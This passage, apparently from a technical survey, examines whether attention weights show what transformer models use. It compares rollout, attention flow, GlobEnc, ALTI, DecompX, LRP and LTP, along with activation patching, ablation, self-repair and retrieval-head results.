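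3. Compute the rest of the layer as usual, including the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward layer.
4. Compare the new vector at "ran" with the original one, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two.

The second step distinguishes this test from Serrano and Smith's, which rescaled the remaining weights. It also avoids a problem with sinks. Deleting a sink changes every other weight in the head, whereas zeroing its value vector changes almost nothing if that vector is already close to zero.

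Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which one cue word determines the right answer. For example, they masked "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does", a choice that depends on "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have obtained the information from somewhere. Raw attention weights highlighted the cue words less well than random scores did. Vector lengths did considerably better, and Value Zeroing did best.

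They also used a simple classifier to predict, from the vector at the masked word in each layer, whether the answer is singular or plural. They then checked whether each method highlights the cue in the layers where the classifier does best. The rank correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for vector lengths and 0.10 for raw weights. This is useful evidence about delivery because it doesn't rely on a person's sense of which words look important.

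To test faithfulness, they blanked out each input word and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This required combining the scores from all layers, which adds assumptions. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation with the fall in probability, but it was only 0.26, or 0.31 after they had trained BERT further on the task, so its scores leave most of the variation unexplained. The correlations for vector lengths were 0.19 and 0.14, and those for raw weights were slightly negative in both cases.

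The method handles sensitivity within a layer better than it handles cancellation. Removing one vector from a sum changes the sum by exactly that vector. In the example with (3, 0) and (−3, 0), zeroing the first value leaves the second uncancelled, so the first position looks important even though the pair added nothing. To detect the cancellation, we would have to zero both values together, and a long text has too many combinations to try them all.

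Like weights and vector lengths, a Value Zeroing score applies to a whole position and doesn't identify which content arrived. It also measures effects only up to the end of the layer. A large change in the vector at "ran" is good evidence that something arrived from "spider", but later layers may not use it.

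## Can attention be traced back to the input through many layers?

Weighted value vectors and Value Zeroing measure what one position passes to another within a single layer. They don't show which input words the information came from, because from layer 2 onwards attention works on vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

In the two-token text "spider ran", the position of "ran" might give "spider" a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4 in layer 1. Its vector then holds information from both words. If it gives "spider" 0.2 and itself 0.8 in layer 2, some of what it retrieves from itself came from "spider" in layer 1. A heat map of layer 2 leaves out this indirect contribution, so "spider" looks unimportant.

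In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) saw the effect of this mixing in a small six-layer model. The attention weights differed clearly between positions in the first couple of layers but were almost uniform above the third. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that the vectors in these higher layers may all hold similar information, in which case it matters less which positions a head attends to.

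The mixing is only partial, though. Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original token from vectors deep inside BERT with high accuracy, which fits the low mixing ratios that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of combining the weights of all layers into one score per input token. Both start by allowing for the residual connection, which bypasses the heads. They average the heads' weights in each layer, and then average the result with the identity matrix, a table in which every position gives itself 1 and everything else 0:

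adjusted weights = ½ × attention weights + ½ × identity

At "ran", this changes the layer 1 weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7, and the layer 2 weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1 and 0.9. "Spider" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself stays at 1.

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices together:

rollout = adjusted weights of the last layer × … × adjusted weights of layer 1

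Rollout amounts to following every path from the final position back to an input token, multiplying the weights along each path, and adding up the products for each token. Two paths lead from "ran" back to "spider". One moves to "spider" in layer 2 and stays there in layer 1, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other stays at "ran" in layer 2 and moves to "spider" in layer 1, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout therefore assigns 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 to "spider" and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to "ran".

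Attention flow uses the same network but treats the adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position without exceeding any capacity. The narrowest pipe on each path limits the flow, so "spider" gets 0.1 by one path and 0.3 by the other, or 0.4 in total. "Ran" gets 0.7, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.7.

| Input token | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
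|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| ran | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.7 |

The flow scores add up to 1.1 because each token gets its own calculation, and both calculations use the pipe with a capacity of 0.9. Flow is also much slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation for rollout and about 10,000 times as much for flow.

### How well did they do?

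For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained the six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time. To find out which words mattered, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They then correlated these changes with the attention scores across 2,000 sentences.

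In the last layer, the average rank correlation with the effect of replacing a word was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. Rollout and flow were clearly better than the last layer's raw weights. On this task, though, tracing attention through six layers was barely better than using the raw weights of the first layer, where each vector still belongs to a single word. Those weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of replacing a word.

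The improvement nearly vanished on a second model, a smaller version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the correlations with gradients in its last layer were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

### What both methods assume

Giving attention and the residual connection equal shares is a guess that fits BERT poorly. It implies that 48% to 49% of each new vector comes from other positions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured less than 20%. The share also varies with model size, from 37% in the smallest BERT to 15% in a large one. If attention's share in the "spider ran" example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, rollout would give "spider" 0.16 instead of 0.37.

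These errors compound with depth. If attention and the residual connection get equal shares at each layer, the residual path through 12 layers preserves about 0.02% of a position's original vector. If the residual connection kept 81% at each layer, the path would preserve about 8%.

Rollout and flow also ignore the value vectors, so they can greatly overstate the contribution of an attention sink. Suppose every position gives an empty first token a weight of 0.9 in every layer. Rollout then moves 45% of the remaining credit to that token in each layer, so after six layers the token has 97% of the credit even though it contributed almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, and they warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that generate text from left to right.

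Neither calculation accounts for feed-forward layers or the sign of a contribution. Because attention weights are never negative, a word that pushes the model away from its answer gets the same kind of credit as a word that supports it.

### Does flow divide the credit fairly?

A mathematical argument seemed to give attention flow a stronger justification. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the amount that player adds to the payoff on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. A player who never adds anything gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

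In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that raw attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values, except in trivial cases. They argued that attention flows can be Shapley values if the players are all positions in one layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof relies on the claim that blocking the flow through one position leaves the flow through its neighbours unchanged.

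Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, pointed out that this claim is false, because flows from positions in the same layer can share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. The claim fails even in the "spider ran" example. "Spider" alone allows a flow of 0.4 and "ran" alone allows 0.7, but together they allow only 1.0. "Spider" adds 0.4 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The Shapley value of "ran" is 0.65. These values differ from the flow scores of 0.4 and 0.7.

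Metzger and colleagues repaired the theorem by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but only because the payoff is already a sum of separate scores, and Metzger and colleagues call the result trivial. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* still cites the original claim without this correction.

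Even a valid proof would do little to show which contents gained access, because the payoff it divides is attention flow, not the model's output. A token can affect the answer without affecting total flow, or have a large flow but a value vector close to zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer, but this doesn't follow.

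*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) tries to connect flow to the output by changing the capacities. In one version, each capacity is the attention weight times its gradient, with negative products set to zero. A large attention weight therefore gets a small capacity if the output is insensitive to it.

### Better numbers for each layer

Most attempts to improve rollout have kept its multiplication but replaced the raw weights with better estimates of what each position contributes. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) used the lengths of the weighted value vectors and included the residual connections and both normalisation steps in each layer. They left out the feed-forward layer's own output because they couldn't split it among the words.

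They measured how each change affected the rank correlation with gradient-based importance in a BERT model trained on film-review sentiment. Ordinary rollout scored −0.24, so it tended to rank the words in the wrong order. Replacing the equal shares with measured ones raised the correlation to 0.19. Using vector lengths gave 0.48 with equal shares and 0.73 with the actual residual vectors. The full method reached 0.77, with similar results for natural language inference (0.78) and hate speech detection (0.72).

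A calculation that includes more of the network can be much less accurate until it includes the rest. Adding only the first of the two normalisation steps lowered the correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, apparently because the second step undoes much of what the first does.

As Bastings and Filippova argued, a method's agreement with gradients is a weak reason to prefer it to gradients. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) reports a more direct test. Their method, ALTI, replaces vector length with their measure of closeness to the combined output, turns the results into shares and multiplies them across layers, as rollout does.

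To compare methods, they removed the words that each one ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell, averaged over several cut-offs up to half the text. For BERT, the falls were as follows, with larger numbers indicating a more faithful ranking:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
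| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc did better than rollout on every task but mostly did worse than integrated gradients, despite correlating highly with a gradient method. Much of ALTI's advantage comes from using closeness instead of length. When Ferrando and colleagues changed only that part of the calculation, the fall on SST-2 grew from 0.134 to 0.300.

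### Keeping the vectors apart

GlobEnc and ALTI still reduce each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer. This loses information that later heads depend on. Suppose the vector at "ran" is the sum of (2, 0) from "spider" and (0, 2) from "the". The two contributions have equal length, so each word gets half the credit. If the next head reads only the second entry, everything it reads from "ran" came from "the", but rollout would still give half the credit to "spider".

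*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input word at every position and passing each one through the network. After each layer, the vectors at a position still add up to the model's actual vector there. In the feed-forward layer, the method divides the activation function's output by its input and multiplies each word's contribution by that ratio. If two words contribute 2 and −1 to a neuron, its input is 1. If it also outputs 1, the ratio is 1 and the contributions stay at 2 and −1. This way of dividing the output among words is an approximation, but it preserves the sum.

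DecompX also follows the pieces through the final classifier. This gives each word a positive or negative amount, and the amounts add up to the score of a particular answer. In one inference example, GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted", which mattered for a different answer from the one the model gave.

DecompX's gains were large. When the highest-ranked words in SST-2 sentences were masked, the probability of the model's answer fell by an average of 0.307 for GlobEnc, 0.340 for integrated gradients, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.627 for DecompX. When the model could see only the top 10% of words as ranked by DecompX, its accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. With the next best vector-based ranking, it fell by 7.34 points. Leaving the classifier out of DecompX reduced its performance more than leaving out the feed-forward layers, so much of the improvement comes from following information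 all the way to the output.

But DecompX takes the attention weights as given. It measures the content that moved from a word, but not the word's influence on the weights. In Vashishth and colleagues' inference model, such a trace would attribute none of the answer to the second sentence, because that sentence affected the answer only through the weights.

### Working backward from the answer

Another family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, LRP passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. In principle, the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score.

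Chefer, Gur and Wolf applied the idea to attention in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). According to *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024), their last step is still a rollout, but of attention weighted by its relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues left this version out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) because it doesn't preserve total relevance within the attention layer and others had found it numerically unstable.

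Later versions of LRP preserve total relevance better, but many hold the attention weights constant, as DecompX does. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also traces relevance through the weights. Where a head multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The value's half goes back to the position that supplied the content, while the weight's half goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and from there to the inputs that determined the weight.

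This approach is appealing for distinguishing selection from delivery, since a word can receive credit for either. But the equal split is a convention, not based on any measurement of the model. Arras and colleagues also note that the softmax step doesn't preserve the total credit, because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

### Tests on models that generate text

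Most of these results come from BERT and similar classifiers. Rollout is still widely used elsewhere, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it and relevance propagation as the two standard methods for transformers. Recent tests on language models suggest that rollout shouldn't be a standard method.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method, LTP, takes the direction that makes the right answer more likely and works backward through both the values and the weights, with a treatment of the softmax that follows AttnLRP. The tasks were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb). For each ranking, they blanked out the top words, and then separately kept only the top words. The score is the probability of the right answer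 in the second case minus the probability in the first, in points, averaged over different numbers of words:

| Ranking | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Raw weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Raw weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

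Rollout did worse in all three tasks than the raw weights it is meant to improve on. It also did worse than chance on Known 1000 and, for Llama-2-7B, on IMDb. Its tendency to favour early tokens may partly explain this. The importance it wrongly assigns to the opening marker can't fully explain it, because the test left special tokens in place and ranked only the others.

The raw weights did surprisingly well on SQuAD, where their average came within three points of LTP. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' results for tasks with two texts. The raw weights were far behind on IMDb, where the evidence is spread over many words. But on Llama-2-7B the averaged weights had the best IMDb score of any method (31.9, against 26.3 for LTP), so the pattern may not hold across models.

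A better measure for each layer doesn't guarantee a better trace either. Information Flow Routes, a later method by Ferrando and Elena Voita, scored below chance on both Known 1000 and IMDb.

ALTI, DecompX and LTP each did best in tests run by the people who proposed them, so there is reason to discount the size of their leads. Rollout's poor results are more convincing because separate groups found them. Rollout also did poorly when *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) ranked genes instead of words. Its faithfulness scores were 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885, while LRP with AttnLRP's rules scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140.

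Researchers agree less on whether a trace has to go through the attention weights. On IMDb, Jantsch and colleagues varied how much relevance LTP sends through the content and how much through the weights and gates that control it. The score was 27.4 with the content alone, 6.5 with the weights and gates alone, and 38.3 with an even split, which suggests that both routes carry information about which words matter. But *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which holds the weights constant, on 60 cases in which language models had failed at tasks such as mathematics and coding. The two methods performed about equally well, and both did better than plain gradients. Tracing through the weights may therefore matter for some tasks and add little on others.

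Tests of whether importance scores are faithful to the model can mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a popular measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. The measure keeps about 80% of the words for a method whose scores average 0.8, but only about 30% for one whose scores average 0.3, so the first method can look more faithful simply because the model receives more of the text. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. No method then dominated on Llama and Mistral models when they tested whether the important words were enough to preserve the output.

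They also propose running each test twice, once with the attention weights recomputed for the altered text and once with the weights frozen at their original values. With frozen weights, a change in the output comes mainly from losing the content that the removed words would have supplied. With recomputed weights, it also reflects changes in where the heads attend. A method could do well on one version and badly on the other, and the frozen version is more relevant to questions about delivery.

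### From a trace to use

Flow would give an upper limit on how much information could have travelled from "spider" to the final position if attention weights were capacities. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI estimate how much did arrive. None of the four methods takes the model's output into account, so "spider" gets the same score whether we ask why the model predicted "web" or why it didn't predict "table". A lot of a word's information can reach the last vector without affecting the prediction.

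DecompX, AttnLRP and LTP come closer to measuring use because they explain a particular output, but they still give one total per word. If "spider" raises the score of "web" by 2 through one path and lowers it by 2 through another, its total is zero, even though the model used the word twice. We also can't tell from a large total which of the word's contents was responsible.

These methods also estimate the effect of a change without making one, so they need checking against actual interventions. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's score for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the effect of activation patching, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and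 their order was close to arbitrary. For this task at least, a good trace can find most of the heads worth testing with a small fraction of the computation needed to patch every one.

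## Do the most heavily attended contents matter when they are removed or swapped?

In an intervention, researchers remove or swap something inside the model, run the remaining layers and measure how the output changes. The methods for tracing attention through many layers estimate a word's contribution without changing the model. Interventions give the most direct evidence that later computation uses a particular content. They can also test whether large attention weights indicate use. If they do, removing heavily weighted contents should change the output more than removing others.

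### Swapping, isolating and blocking

Activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues used with their stories about drinks, replaces a vector with one from another input, and the choice of that input determines which content changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while vectors from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" do the reverse. Setting the same vectors to zero would remove both. Patching can therefore test one of the many contents at a position, which neither an attention weight nor ablating the whole position can do.

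The result also depends on the direction of the swap. In noising, a researcher puts vectors from the altered prompt into the original run and looks for swaps that break the answer. In denoising, the researcher puts vectors from the original prompt into the altered run and looks for swaps that restore the answer. Suppose a neuron predicts "Prize" only if it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace". Noising either word breaks the answer, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. Suppose instead that either of two heads can supply a name without the other. Noising one head changes nothing, but denoising one is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and that neither result implies the other.

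Path patching sends the swapped vector to only one chosen later component, and everything else receives the original. This shows whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

Attention knockout blocks a connection between positions by setting its attention weight to zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked chosen connections in every head of a layer. They used about 1,200 factual prompts each for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in several neighbouring middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came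 from earlier layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found a similar dependence on subject and non-subject words for English and non-English prompts, concentrated in layers 10 to 20.

These results show that information needed for the answer travels directly from the subject to the last position, but not that it travels through connections with large weights. Geva and colleagues chose connections by word type and blocked them in every head. Knockout also removes all the contents of a position at once, and the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers.

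### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The best-known use of these methods is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the model's preference for the right name by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, where logits are the raw scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour this measure, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

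Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, replacing what each head sent directly to the logits with vectors from sentences containing three unrelated names. Three heads in the later layers contributed most to the right answer, and these "name movers" gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. The more weight they gave a name, the more they raised its score (correlation above 0.81). When Wang and colleagues applied these heads' output-value matrices to a name's vector, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For these heads, a large weight on "Mary" is good evidence that the name was passed on and used.

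Attention weights are a less reliable guide one step earlier in the computation. The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because four earlier heads reduce their attention to "John". These earlier heads give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. The information they pass on includes the position of the first "John", which matters more than the name, although a heat map would suggest that they pass on the name.

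Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the heads that supply this signal to find out where it came from. Altering the position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. On this route, the model depends on where "John" appeared and hardly at all on the name itself.

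### Heads that attend to a name and lower its probability

Two other heads in the circuit attend to the names but lower the probability of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output-value matrices, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. A heat map would show a large weight on "Mary" for both kinds of head, although one kind raises the probability of "Mary" and the other lowers it.

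McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of these heads does in ordinary text:

1. At "and" in "All's fair in love and", earlier layers have already made "love" a likely next word.
2. The head attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2 small's predictions. In 78% of the position pairs with a large weight in this head, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

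The large weight on "love" does indicate that the content matters, though as something to suppress. The prediction "love" is already in the residual stream at "and" before this head acts, and its presence there causes the large weight. This reverses the order assumed when inferring access from attention weight. The weight is therefore a sign that "love" was delivered earlier, probably through other heads.

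### Why a null result doesn't show that a content went unused

To check whether they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew about. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, which removes the particular name but keeps the information that it is a name. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, including some that had barely contributed before the ablation. They identified eight of these "backup name movers". If they had relied on ablation alone, they might have concluded that the original name movers hardly mattered.

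They suspected that the model had learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later attention layers also compensate for an ablated one in models trained without dropout. Some of the compensation doesn't need spare heads, because the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress when the name movers no longer make "Mary" likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this explains 39% of the compensation in the task.

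Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text, ablating one head at a time in several families of models. They defined it as

compensation = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many heads in later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

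Perhaps 30% of the recovery after a head's output was removed came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalisation enlarges what is left. If everything grows by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3 without any head changing its behaviour.

When removing a heavily attended content has no measured effect, the model may not have used it, the content may have reached the output by another route, or later components may have compensated for its loss. The measure may also be too coarse. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task where it was right 99.5% of the time and on arithmetic where it was never right. Accuracy in arithmetic couldn't fall any further, whatever Huang removed, and in copying the model could become much less confident without changing its answer.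 The log-probability of the right answer still registered these changes.

A null result is more convincing if the researcher also removes the likely backups, uses a continuous measure, and shows that restoring the content in an altered run doesn't help. Even then, it is hard to rule out a remaining route. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, including the backups, and reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model should have similar effects. For some sets of heads found by search, the two resulting logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, which is close to the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

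In practice, though, compensation rarely hides the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that McGrath and colleagues found it made up for about 70% of the original effect, and the remaining 30% is often large enough to detect. A small measured effect is therefore likely an underestimate, but it is still useful evidence.

### Why a large effect needs controls too

A common way to ablate an attention head in code can remove something other than that head. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a slice of an attention layer's output after the output projection had mixed the heads. The measured effects were almost unrelated to those from a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods' five most important heads had none in common.

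Huang used the correct method, choosing the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and testing them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. The evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it got weaker in a larger run. Part of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

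The importance of a head also does not imply that the content it attends to most is important. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating them changed the probability of the right token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, were attention sinks that put their weight on the first token.

Patching and ablation can also give different results for the same heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that patching heads may change an answer that other components would preserve if those heads were ablated. It also notes that restoring the original behaviour by patching a set of heads doesn't prove that those heads are sufficient by themselves, because the rest of the model is still running.

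### Do weights over earlier layers predict what removal costs?

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, made a direct comparison between softmax weights and the cost of removing what they point to. The weights in this study are spread over depth instead of tokens. Instead of simply adding up the outputs of earlier layers, a newer design called block attention residuals has each attention or feed-forward sublayer use a softmax to divide a total of 1 among four kinds of source:

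- the original token embedding
- the most recently completed block of layers
- older completed blocks
- the current, unfinished block.

Javadov tested a model of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters on 200 prompts. Each prompt listed some keys with their values and then asked for the value of one key, with four answers to choose from. To remove a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. The cost is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer:

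| Sublayer | Source | Average weight | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Attention | Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Attention | Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Attention | Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Feed-forward | Current block | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward | Embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Feed-forward | Latest completed block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
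| Feed-forward | Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but about five times the effect. The embedding's effect is a fall of 6.38 in the right answer's log-probability, which divides its probability by about 590, while the current block's is a fall of 1.25, which divides it by 3.5. Javadov concludes that average weights can suggest which pathways to test, but are not evidence of what the model depends on.

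This conclusion is right about the size of the effects, but the weights match their order better than it suggests. Within each sublayer, the weights rank the four sources in order of effect, except that the top two are reversed. Averaging may also exaggerate the mismatch, because the weights are averaged over all layers, while almost all of the embedding's effect occurs in the first third. Weights measured layer by layer might have predicted the effects better.

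Javadov's comparison model gives a simpler reason for caution. It is an ordinary transformer loaded into the same design, with a fixed schedule of weights that doesn't depend on the text. The current block gets an average weight of 0.840 in both kinds of sublayer, but removing it worsens performance by 2.64 in the attention sublayers and by 8.82 in the feed-forward ones.

The study covers one trained model on one artificial task, and the model chose correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing a source rescales the weights on the others, so they may replace what is missing. These weights apply to stages of the network, so the results bear on attention between tokens only by analogy.

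### Do models attend most to the records they need?

Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, ran a closer test that examined attention between tokens, using tasks where the experimenter knows which facts determine the answer. Each prompt contains several records, such as "The code for NARO is 4821", followed by a question. To remove a record, Allchin blocked tokens outside it from attending to it in every layer.

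Results from the simplest task strongly support using attention weights to identify which contents matter. In this task, only one record had the right key, and small transformers trained for the study attended most heavily to that record in 99% of the examples they solved. Blocking it changed the answer 98% of the time, while blocking another record at random never did.

The match was worse when a later record updated an earlier one. In the small models, the smallest set of records that covered 90% of the attention weight always included at least one obsolete record. Allchin found a similar problem in larger pretrained models. Qwen2.5-3B answered 99% of these questions correctly. Blocking the current record changed every correct answer, and blocking a random one changed none. Yet in 58% of the solved examples, some obsolete record got more attention than the current one at the answer position.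 For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 43%.

Much of this came from an attention sink. In both Qwen models, the first record got more attention than any other in all 2,000 examples used to train a record selector. Attention rollout also ranked the first record highest every time. An obsolete record that came first therefore looked important because of its position, and leaving out those cases lowered the figures to 48% and 29%.

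Allchin then tested how well the models could answer if they saw only the two records with the most attention. On the questions each model had solved with the full context, the results were:

| Records chosen by | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention, ignoring the first record | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rollout | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rollout, ignoring the first record | 0.15 | 0.14 |

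Ignoring the first record removed most of the failure in the raw weights. They still often ranked an obsolete record above the current one, but the current one was usually in the top two. Rollout failed with or without this correction. The claim that attention misses the evidence is therefore too strong for raw weights on this task.

Removing the obsolete records also gives a null result, since the model still answers correctly when given only the current record. But when Allchin blocked the current record, the model switched to an obsolete value, so the old content was available for an answer even though the answer didn't normally depend on it. Planting several copies of the correct record has a similar effect, because blocking any one of them leaves the others.

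Attention at the answer position can also miss records that the model needs. In another task, the queried record points to a second record, which points to a third that holds the value. Small models sometimes resolved the middle step at an earlier position, so the final position did not need to attend to it. When Allchin kept only the three most heavily attended records, accuracy ranged from 41% to 98% depending on the training run. With only the three records in the chain, it was at least 99%.

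These tests remove whole records, so they can't identify which content of a record mattered. The pretrained models also chose from a list of answers, which is easier to score than free text but less like ordinary use. Evidence from more natural material supports the same conclusion, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removed tokens from mathematical problems and web text while leaving sinks in place. Its own measure of contribution identified the tokens that mattered for prediction more reliably than attention did.

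### When weights do predict the effect of removal

Attention weights are most informative when the task is to look something up and we read the weights of the heads that do the lookup. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found such heads by hiding a short sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model about it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head counts as retrieving a token if it gives that token its largest weight and the model writes that token next. The head's retrieval score depends on how much of the hidden sentence it retrieves this way.

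A high score alone doesn't prove that the head did the copying, because another head could have copied the same token. But the 2024 study argues that some methods of compressing a long context make models less factual because they remove these heads. It also found that later versions of a model, such as those trained further for chat, use the same retrieval heads as the original, so researchers may not need to identify them again for each version.

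Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a more general way to choose heads. They gave each head one coefficient and predicted the importance of a source, such as a word or a sentence in the prompt, as follows:

importance = sum over heads of (head's coefficient × head's weight on the source)

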